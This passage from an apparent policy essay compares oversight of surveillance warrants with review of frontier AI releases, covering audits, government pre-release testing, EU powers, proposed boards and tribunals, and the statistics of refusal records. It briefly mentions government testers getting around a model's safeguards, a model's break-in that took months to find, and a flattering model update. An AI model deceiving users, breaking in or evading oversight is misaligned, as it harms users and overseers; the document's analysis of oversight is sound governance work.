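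In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Aidan Homewood and colleagues propose that an outsider check whether a company followed its safety framework. Anthropic already hires a firm to do a procedural check of this kind, and Illinois will make one compulsory. Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that reviews cost money and could damage a company's reputation or expose its secrets. They suggest borrowing safeguards from other industries, and controlled access of the kind Illinois allows would reduce the risk of leaks. But if the public sees only a short verdict, it can't tell how thorough the review was.

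### Government tests before release

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute test some models before release under voluntary agreements. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US center's predecessor that covered access to major new models before and after release.

Testers at these institutes can try to get dangerous help from a model or defeat its safeguards, so they do not depend entirely on the company's results. They can also draw on government expertise on biological weapons, cyberattacks and other subjects. But they normally see only the model the company provides, not its internal discussions about whether to release it. Companies can fix problems the testers find, as the government can revise a draft warrant application after a judge reacts to it.

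These agreements give neither institute a veto, so a poor test result does not block a release by itself. In late 2024, for example, both institutes tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and found that they could usually get around its built-in safeguards. Anthropic still released the model. The institutes had not advised against release, and a company may have other protections around a model.

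### The EU's power to restrict a model

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models on the market before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

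A company can demonstrate compliance by signing the Code of Practice. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model by the time it goes on the European market. In some cases, they may send the full report slightly later. They also agree to have qualified outside evaluators test the model before release. A company can skip this step if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company has searched for a suitable evaluator and found none. The company chooses the evaluator, who advises on the release but does not have to approve it.

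The Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

The AI Office can demand documents and test a model itself. If it finds a serious risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This makes the EU's reviewer the most powerful in the laws covered here, but companies can release a model without waiting for its decision. Recalling a model is of limited use if the company has published its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, because other people may already have copies.

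### Early access and export controls in the United States

In spring 2026 the White House considered making companies get approval before releasing AI models. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested licensing models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the technology industry and others in the White House pushed back.

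President Trump asked for cooperation instead in the order he signed on 2 June. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. A model above a threshold would become a "covered frontier model", and its developer could then give the government up to 30 days of access before other trusted partners received it. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

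The order states that it does not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". But *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the government's new test could be the basis for a compulsory system, because a regulator needs a way to tell when a model has become dangerous. The test covers only cyber abilities, so it would not identify a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

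Within about two weeks of the order, the government had barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a ban the Brennan Center (2026) called chaotic. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, said export controls had forced Fable and the related Mythos model out of public access, and described the result as "de facto licensing". The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation reached much the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026), and added that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 appeared to be available only to a small group of US companies at the government's request.

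These critics are right that "voluntary" is misleading if a company expects the government to restrict its model anyway. The government can now block a release in practice, as the FISC can block a wiretap. However, a FISC judge applies a published legal standard and must explain a refusal in writing, and the courts count refusals every year. The administration, by contrast, finalised its framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished and that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

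Secrecy could also make the review less effective. If developers don't know the government's threshold, they can't easily hold back models that would fail, as applicants to a strict court hold back applications that would be rejected. The government has a good reason to keep details of a hacking test secret, since they could help attackers or let a company train its model to pass. It could still publish the procedure, the deadlines and the number of models it restricts.

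### Proposals that could stop a release

Stix and colleagues proposed an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board in 2025 to control how a company uses its own models. The board would enforce the company's safety framework and its rules on which employees may use a model and for what. Before using a new system internally, the company would give cleared staff and relevant government agencies a document describing the system's abilities, test results and safeguards.

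Such a board could act earlier than any release gate. Its main weakness is that the company would appoint it and could presumably dismiss it. Stix and colleagues addressed their proposals to companies, but suggested that governments could offer them help with energy supplies and security in return for more information. That might make companies more willing to share information, but a government that wants its country's AI companies to succeed may not be a demanding reviewer. The board would also need to treat large tests as internal deployment, or it could miss an incident like the one at Hugging Face.

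*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes a market in private regulators. Governments would set the results they want and license private firms to achieve them, and AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of these firms. Competition would give the firms a reason to find better and cheaper methods than a government agency might.

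Private regulators also have a reason to compete by being lenient, since their customers are the companies they regulate. Hadfield and Clark propose that the government monitor the private regulators and have the power to take away their licences. This should work where failures are frequent enough to measure. It is less convincing for catastrophic risks, because a careless regulator could go years without a disaster. The government would need to re-examine a sample of each regulator's approvals, including some that had caused no trouble.

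*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing independent examiners inside AI companies. National security and health agencies would define levels of danger and the safeguards each level requires, much as the US government classifies nuclear facilities. The proposal cites the Pentagon's practice of stationing inspectors in weapons factories to spot problems before a weapon misfires.

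Resident examiners would have much better access to facts than a judge who reads an application. But they may come to sympathise with the people they work beside, and they may not act on what they see. Bank supervisors knew about serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023, and the Federal Reserve later concluded that the supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix them. Rotating examiners between companies and publishing unresolved findings would help with both problems.

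The expertise available also limits every outside body. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one has since moved to Anthropic, one to OpenAI, and one to California's emergency services agency, which handles incident reports under SB 53. Such moves carry knowledge both into and out of government, but they also show that few people do this work and that reviewers and companies often recruit from the same group.

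A tribunal modelled on the FISC would be more formal. The company would submit a sworn application describing the model, the tests and the safeguards. Technical staff would question the company about it, and a judge would approve the release, attach conditions or refuse. An outside lawyer or scientist could argue against the company in difficult cases.

Judges would struggle to assess the evidence on their own, and a long hearing could delay a useful product. A board like the Dutch one, which includes a technical expert and decides most requests within a week, might partly solve both problems. However, a surveillance request is usually much simpler than the case for releasing a new model. A tribunal might manage this by setting conditions for a whole family of models and hearing only the releases that depart from them, similar to the FISC's yearly approvals under Section 702. Someone would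 then need to check that each release met the conditions.

### How the arrangements compare with the warrant evidence

Five features made a difference in the surveillance cases: the reviewer's own access to facts, an opposing argument, an audit of past approvals, published counts, and protection for the reviewer against being abolished by the body it reviews.

| Arrangement | Own access to facts | Opposing argument | Audit of past approvals | Published counts | Safe from the company |
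|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Little | No | No | Incidents | Yes |
| Illinois audit | Yes | No | Compliance only | Incidents, from 2029 | Yes, but the company picks the auditor |
| Internal audit team | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Voluntary compliance review | If the company agrees | No | Compliance only | Optional | No |
| US and British institutes | To the model | No | No | No | The company can withdraw |
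| EU AI Office | Yes, on demand | No | Possible | Not required | Yes |
| Internal Deployment Overseeing Board | Yes | Not specified | Possible | Not specified | No |
| Licensed verifier | If the licence requires it | No | By the government | If the licence requires it | Partly |
| Resident examiners | Yes | Not specified | Possible | Not specified | Yes, if set up by law |
| Tribunal on the FISC model | Little | Sometimes | No | Yes | Yes |

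The table describes each arrangement's design, and several have no track record yet. Arrangements that are "safe from the company" may still not last. Congress could override the state laws, and the Trump administration strongly opposes state regulation of AI developers.

The role most often missing from these laws and proposals is an opponent, someone whose job is to argue against releasing a particular model. Auditors check what happened and testers look for weaknesses, but neither has that job. Adding an opponent would probably cost little compared with the tests themselves. Without access to the company's records, though, an opponent would still miss facts the company omitted, as an amicus probably would have missed the omissions in the Carter Page case.

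None of the laws clearly requires companies to publish how many releases their reviewers delayed, changed or refused. Illinois will publish anonymous information about incidents. Readers will learn more about harm from this than they would from a count of refusals, but nothing about how the internal review works.

### A safeguard test on an older version

Suppose a company tests a model's safeguards in March, and they block 980 of 1,000 attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help. The company then trains the model further to improve its programming, but nobody repeats the test. In May the release team tells the safety committee that the model blocks 98 percent of attacks. That was true of the March version, but the new version would block only 850 of the 1,000 attempts, so 150 would succeed instead of 20.

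The committee could easily approve the release because the figure matches a real test report. An FBI supervisor reviewing a Woods File could make the same kind of mistake by confirming that a document supports a statement without checking whether the document is about the right subject.

A summary published under California's law probably wouldn't reveal the problem unless it named the version tested. An employee who noticed could report it, and a false claim about the model's safeguards could break the law. Illinois also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it excuses those made reasonably and in good faith, and the release team may honestly have believed the figure.

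The Illinois auditor could compare the test records with the released model, but might arrive months after the release. The auditor might also find no violation if the company's framework does not promise to test the final version. An internal audit team could catch the error if it checked releases before they went out, but most internal auditors review a sample afterwards.

Government testers or an outside evaluator under the EU's Code would have a good chance of noticing the company's mistake if they tested the May version, because their results would be much worse than the company's. If the company had given them the March version for early access, they would repeat the mistake. This is a realistic risk, since a long early-access period gives a company more time to change the model afterwards.

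If the rules required a company to release the same version it tested, a licensed verifier or resident examiner would catch a mismatch. A tribunal might miss it, because the judge would see nothing wrong in the sworn statement unless the tribunal's staff had learned to ask which version the company tested.

The most reliable fix may be a check in the company's own release software. A hash is a short code calculated from a model's files, and it changes if any part of the files changes. The test report would record the hash of the tested model, and the software would block the release if the final model's hash was different. Like the FBI's decision to leave Section 702 data out of searches by default, this would prevent a common mistake without relying on a reviewer's attention.

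The check would also block releases after harmless changes, so someone would have to decide when a new test is unnecessary. The release team is poorly placed to do this because it wants the launch to go ahead. An outside auditor could review those exceptions, and would need to read far less than the company's full safety case.

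## Where the warrant cases and the AI cases agree and differ

The table compares fifteen reviewers of surveillance requests or AI systems. "None known" means that nothing public indicates otherwise.

| Reviewer | Applicant submits | Facts come from | Opponent | Refusal binds | Later audit | Published counts | Who can weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISC | Sworn application | FBI | Sometimes, an amicus | Yes | Justice Department, a sample | Requests, changes, refusals | Congress |
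| Utah judges | Sworn statement | Police | No | Yes, but police can resubmit | If a defendant objects | Researchers' count | State lawmakers |
| FBI lawyers (searches) | Form with written reasons | FBI agent | No | Yes | Justice Department | Searches, not refusals | FBI, within the law |
| British commissioners | Minister's decision | Agency | No | Yes | Own inspectors | Requests, refusals | Parliament; a minister sets the budget |
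| Dutch board | Minister's decision | Agency, plus own expertise | No | Yes | Second oversight body | Requests, refusals, revisions | Parliament |
| Canada's commissioner | Minister's reasons | Agency | No | Yes | Not by the commissioner | All decisions, with reasons | Parliament |
| OpenAI advisory group | Test and safeguard reports | Company staff | None known | No | None known | None | Company leaders |
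| OpenAI board committee | Briefings | Company leaders | None known | Yes | None known | Court testimony only | Nonprofit's board, within legal commitments |
| Anthropic's two officials | Risk Report | Company staff | Colleagues' criticism | Yes | Outside firm, procedure only | None | Anthropic's board |
| METR (for Anthropic) | Risk Report, agreed access | Mostly Anthropic | METR's own criticism | No | Its reviews are mostly retrospective | Its own reviews | Anthropic |
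| Google's launch forum | Test results | Company staff | None known | Unclear | None known | None | Google |
| Microsoft's use review | Planned use | Product team | None known | In some cases | None known | Submissions, not refusals | Microsoft |
| Meta's privacy review | Questionnaire | Product team | None known | Sets launch conditions | Outside assessor | Reviews, not refusals | Meta, within an FTC order |
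| US and British institutes | The model | Own tests | No | No | No | None | Governments; companies can withdraw |
| EU AI Office | Framework, model report | Company, plus own tests | No | Yes, but after release | Possible | Not required | EU lawmakers |

Nearly every reviewer, whether a court or a company committee, depends on the applicant for facts. The US and British institutes and the EU's AI Office can run their own tests but cannot refuse a release in advance. Only the Dutch board has both some knowledge of its own and the power to refuse in advance.

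An opponent rarely takes part in either the warrant cases or the AI cases. Among the AI reviewers, METR comes closest to filling that role, though it usually publishes its criticism after Anthropic has made its decision.

All six surveillance reviewers can block a request before anyone acts on it. For AI releases, only people inside the companies routinely have that power, and outsiders mostly advise or step in later.

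Whether reviewers publish counts of their refusals depends more on who employs them than on whether they review surveillance or AI. The FISC and its British, Dutch and Canadian counterparts publish these counts, while the FBI's lawyers and the AI companies do not. The FBI's internal review resembles the companies' reviews in most of the respects compared here, but Justice Department lawyers audit the searches it approves. No outsider has both the duty and the access to audit release decisions at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

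### What changed behaviour

Four explanations could account for the improvements in the surveillance cases.

| Explanation | Best case for it | Case against it |
|---|---|---|
| An outside auditor of approved cases | Justice Department reviews exposed the FBI's improper searches, and reforms followed | Reviewers found about 390 problems in FBI surveillance applications from 2014 to 2019, but nobody combined the results |
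| Defaults and written reasons in the tool | The share of FBI searches failing the standard fell by two thirds after the 2021 changes | A drop-down list of reasons, added in 2019, did not prevent the violations of 2020 and 2021 |
| An opposing voice | In 2018 amici proposed the written reasons that the FBI later had to give | One of those amici made a similar proposal in 2015, and the court approved the FBI's rules without it |
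| Power to refuse | The NSA gave up one kind of collection in 2017 while the court was withholding its yearly approval | None of 29 audited FBI applications met the documentation rule, though the court could have refused each one |

Audits were probably necessary, because no one could have demanded a remedy for violations that hadn't been found. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded that the FBI's problems with searches came to light because of oversight. But the neglected reviews of surveillance applications show that an audit achieves little unless someone has to act on it.

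The changes to the search tool have the clearest link to a lower error rate. The failure of the drop-down list suggests that agents needed to write out the facts of the case, because choosing a category was too easy. Some still avoided the requirement. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, one employee labelled a search for an American as a search for a foreigner so they could read the results without writing a reason. The search met the legal standard, so a rule that tested only the outcome would have missed the evasion.

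The evidence that an opposing voice helps is weaker, because much else had changed by the time the amici did better in 2018. In 2025 the court gave amici a broader task. ODNI reports that the court asked them how the government's legal arguments for drug-trafficking surveillance would affect the government's other Section 702 procedures. Someone arguing the opposing side within an AI company could similarly ask what a decision on one model would commit the company to for the next.

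The power to refuse helps most when the reviewer already knows about a problem. It did not help the judges in the Carter Page case, who had no reason to use it.

These explanations seem more convincing together than separately. The surveillance court could press the FBI because auditors had found violations. Compliance improved most clearly after the FBI changed its search tool, though nobody has measured each reform's effect.

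### Where the warrant record is too hopeful

AI companies write their own release standards and can revise them shortly before an assessment, as Anthropic did in July 2026. Judges apply a fixed standard to warrants, and a company committee would probably do less well with a standard that the company's leaders can change.

Even a fixed standard leaves much to the individual reviewer. De Figueiredo and colleagues found that some Utah judges approved nearly every warrant application, while others in the same district approved fewer than 80 percent. The applications may have differed somewhat, but the researchers expected those differences to even out over time. A company that rewrote its thresholds in precise terms would still need to check whether different reviewers applied them the same way.

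A second difference is that surveillance permissions expire. A FISC order against an American lasts up to 90 days, and the FBI's internal approval for a search lasts at most 180. Each renewal gives a reviewer another chance to notice a mistake, although nobody can undo the reading of a private message.

A company can also withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, as OpenAI did with its flattering GPT-4o update, but it can't withdraw one whose weights it has published. Stix and colleagues looked for lessons in other dangerous industries, focusing on biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides, which they considered most similar to AI in how quickly, widely and irreversibly harm can spread. These are probably better guides than warrants for deciding whether to publish weights.

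Commercial competition also makes AI review harder. An AI company may lose customers during a delay, a pressure the FBI doesn't face while a judge considers an application. Stix and colleagues expect this pressure to grow if AI can automate AI research, because the leading company could use its best model to extend its lead, a dynamic they call "winner takes all". If a committee restricted internal use, the company might then lose much more than the sales of one product.

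Investigators also face pressure, because they fear missing an attack. But a rival's conduct does not lower the legal standard for a search, whereas OpenAI and Google both allow themselves to consider competitors' weaker safeguards.

### Where it is partly too gloomy

Release committees have more time for each decision than most judges who review warrants. In Utah, de Figueiredo and colleagues found almost no relationship between the length of an officer's statement and the time a judge spent on it (a correlation of 0.07). The correlation was no higher when they counted only the words describing the facts of the case. A committee that sees a few major models a year can spend days on each, so Utah's three-minute reviews are a poor guide to what it could do.

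AI companies also have reviewers who understand the technology. Some evidence from Utah suggests that relevant training matters. Judges with law degrees had about 0.4 times the odds of approving an application that judges without them had, after the researchers controlled for other characteristics. Only about 7 percent of the judges lacked a law degree, and the researchers warned against reading their results as cause and effect.

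This advantage belongs mainly to internal reviewers. An outside tribunal would need to hire experts or rely on the company's explanations. If it relied on the company, the warrant record may overstate how well its review would work.

A mistaken surveillance order against one target usually harms fewer people than the release of a dangerous model. The same rate of wrongful approvals would therefore be worse for AI, which makes the surveillance record too optimistic a guide. But when a product reaches millions of people, some of them are likely to notice a problem. Users complained about the GPT-4o update within days, while most targets of FISA orders never learn that the orders existed.

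Wide use helps reveal only the harms that users can see. Anthropic took months to find a break-in by one of its models, and a catastrophic failure could do its damage before anyone had time to respond. Surveillance can also affect most of a country without people knowing, as the phone records programme did for seven years.

### What a short record can show

The small number of releases leaves time for careful review but makes the results hard to interpret. A committee that has considered 20 releases and refused none might never refuse anything, or it might refuse one in ten on average and have approved all 20 by chance.

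Let *p* be the true chance that the committee refuses a release. The chance that it approves *n* releases in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. We can find the highest refusal rate that is still consistent with the record, at 95 percent confidence, by setting that chance to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 20 releases, this gives 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139, or 13.9 percent. If the true rate were higher, 20 approvals in a row would happen less than 5 percent of the time.

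| Decisions, with no refusals | Highest refusal rate consistent with the record |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 257 | 1.2% |

The last row uses the Department of Justice's (2026) count of surveillance and search applications that the FISC received in 2025. The row is hypothetical because the court in fact refused 7 percent of them in whole or part. A release committee with the same refusal rate would have about a 23 percent chance of approving 20 releases in a row (0.93²⁰ = 0.23). Twenty straight approvals are therefore weak evidence that a committee is more lenient than the court.

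A company would need 299 decisions without a refusal to bring the limit below 1 percent. At six major releases a year, that would take about 50 years.

The formula assumes that each release has the same chance of refusal and that one decision does not affect another. Neither assumption is likely to be true of AI models. A small update is easier to approve than a much more capable model, and versions of one model often share the same safeguards. If 20 releases came from five model families and the committee in effect made one decision per family, the limit would be 45.1 percent instead of 13.9 percent.

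A few known refusals don't help much in estimating a refusal rate if the total number of reviews is unknown. Kolter testified that OpenAI's board committee had formally requested a delay twice. If the committee had reviewed ten models, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for its underlying rate of such requests would run from about 2.5 to 56 percent, compared with about 0.2 to 7 percent if it had reviewed 100.

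The same arithmetic limits an audit. If an auditor examined 20 releases and correctly found no wrongful approvals, the true rate of wrongful approvals could still be as high as 13.9 percent. For rare but very serious failures, examining each decision in depth is more useful than waiting for a reliable percentage.

### How to find evidence of deterrence

Defenders of a release committee could object that refusals are the wrong thing to count, because a good committee deters bad proposals before the formal review.

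Clarke made this argument about the FISC, and it depends on three conditions: requests are burdensome, applicants can predict the ruling, and they apply often enough to learn. AI releases meet these conditions less well. By the time a committee sees a finished model, the company has already paid to train it, so asking for approval is a small burden compared with giving up the release. The company's thresholds may be vague, and it has few past decisions to learn from.

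Staff therefore have less reason than the FBI to drop a proposal and more opportunity to improve it, because they can ask a colleague on the committee what would cause trouble and add a safeguard before submitting it. If deterrence works at AI companies, we would expect to see it mainly in such changes.

The refusal count will miss those changes, but the company's own records may not:

| Record | Possible sign of deterrence | What else could explain it |
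|---|---|---|
| Dated drafts, starting with the first release plan | The team removes a risky feature after reading the standard | The feature was expensive or worked badly |
| Withdrawn proposals, with reasons | The team abandons a plan after an early warning | The plan returns later as a "trial" or for internal use |
| Changes before submission, and who asked for them | The team adds a safeguard because it expects an objection | The team had already planned the safeguard |

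The usual figure of 93 percent for first-time warrant approvals in Utah leaves out applications that officers withdrew before a decision. With these included, judges approved 89.9 percent of first submissions and denied 6.2 percent, and officers withdrew 3.9 percent, according to de Figueiredo and colleagues. Officers later won approval for about seven in ten of the denied or withdrawn applications, so the denial or withdrawal did no more than delay most of these searches.

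A missing request can also be a sign that the applicant is avoiding a particular reviewer. Some Utah officers told the researchers that they had held back an application until a more favourable judge came on shift. A team at a company could similarly wait for a sceptical committee member to go on leave, or take its proposal to a different committee. An auditor would need to find out what happened to each withdrawn proposal.

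Applicants may also switch to a route that doesn't require approval. The FBI made about 29,200 requests in 2025 using national security letters, which demand certain phone, internet and financial records without a judge's permission, according to the Department of Justice. One year's total can't show whether agents used the letters to avoid the court, but anyone studying deterrence would need to check. For AI, the alternative route is internal deployment. A strict review of public releases could lead a company to keep its riskiest model for its own staff, and the review would then look successful to anyone who counted only releases.

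The FBI's batch searches provide some evidence that requiring approval deters searches. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General reported 170 approved batches in the year to February 2023, 45 the next year and 23 the year after. FBI witnesses attributed at least part of the decline to the need for a lawyer's approval. But the figures leave out refused requests, and new penalties began during the same period, so we can't tell how many batches the approval rule prevented.

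A newer FBI tool could produce better evidence. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General describes a "Query Assistant", due to launch in August 2025, which rates a proposed search as low, medium or high risk before the agent runs it. Some witnesses feared that the tool would discourage useful searches. If the FBI recorded each rating and whether the agent went ahead, auditors could examine the abandoned searches and count how many would have been proper. An AI company could keep similar records of the checks it runs before a formal review.

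If fear of refusal has been deterring bad proposals, more of them should also appear when a review is weakened. Something like this seems to have happened in the Netherlands, where careless requests became a problem after the intelligence services cut back their internal legal checks. Companies change their committees and frameworks often enough to allow similar comparisons, provided they keep the earlier drafts.

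Much of this material would contain trade secrets or details of a model's weaknesses, so an auditor could read it in confidence while the company published the totals. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts must publish the numbers of orders granted, modified and denied, and how often the FISC decided that appointing an amicus was not appropriate. A company could follow this precedent by publishing how often it skipped a test that its framework normally requires.

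Better records might lead employees to raise doubts in conversation instead of in writing, because they would know that an auditor will read their drafts. Automatic records of model versions, test results and changes to safeguards would be harder to avoid, though they would not show why someone made a change. An auditor would still have to interview the people involved, including those whose proposals never reached the committee.
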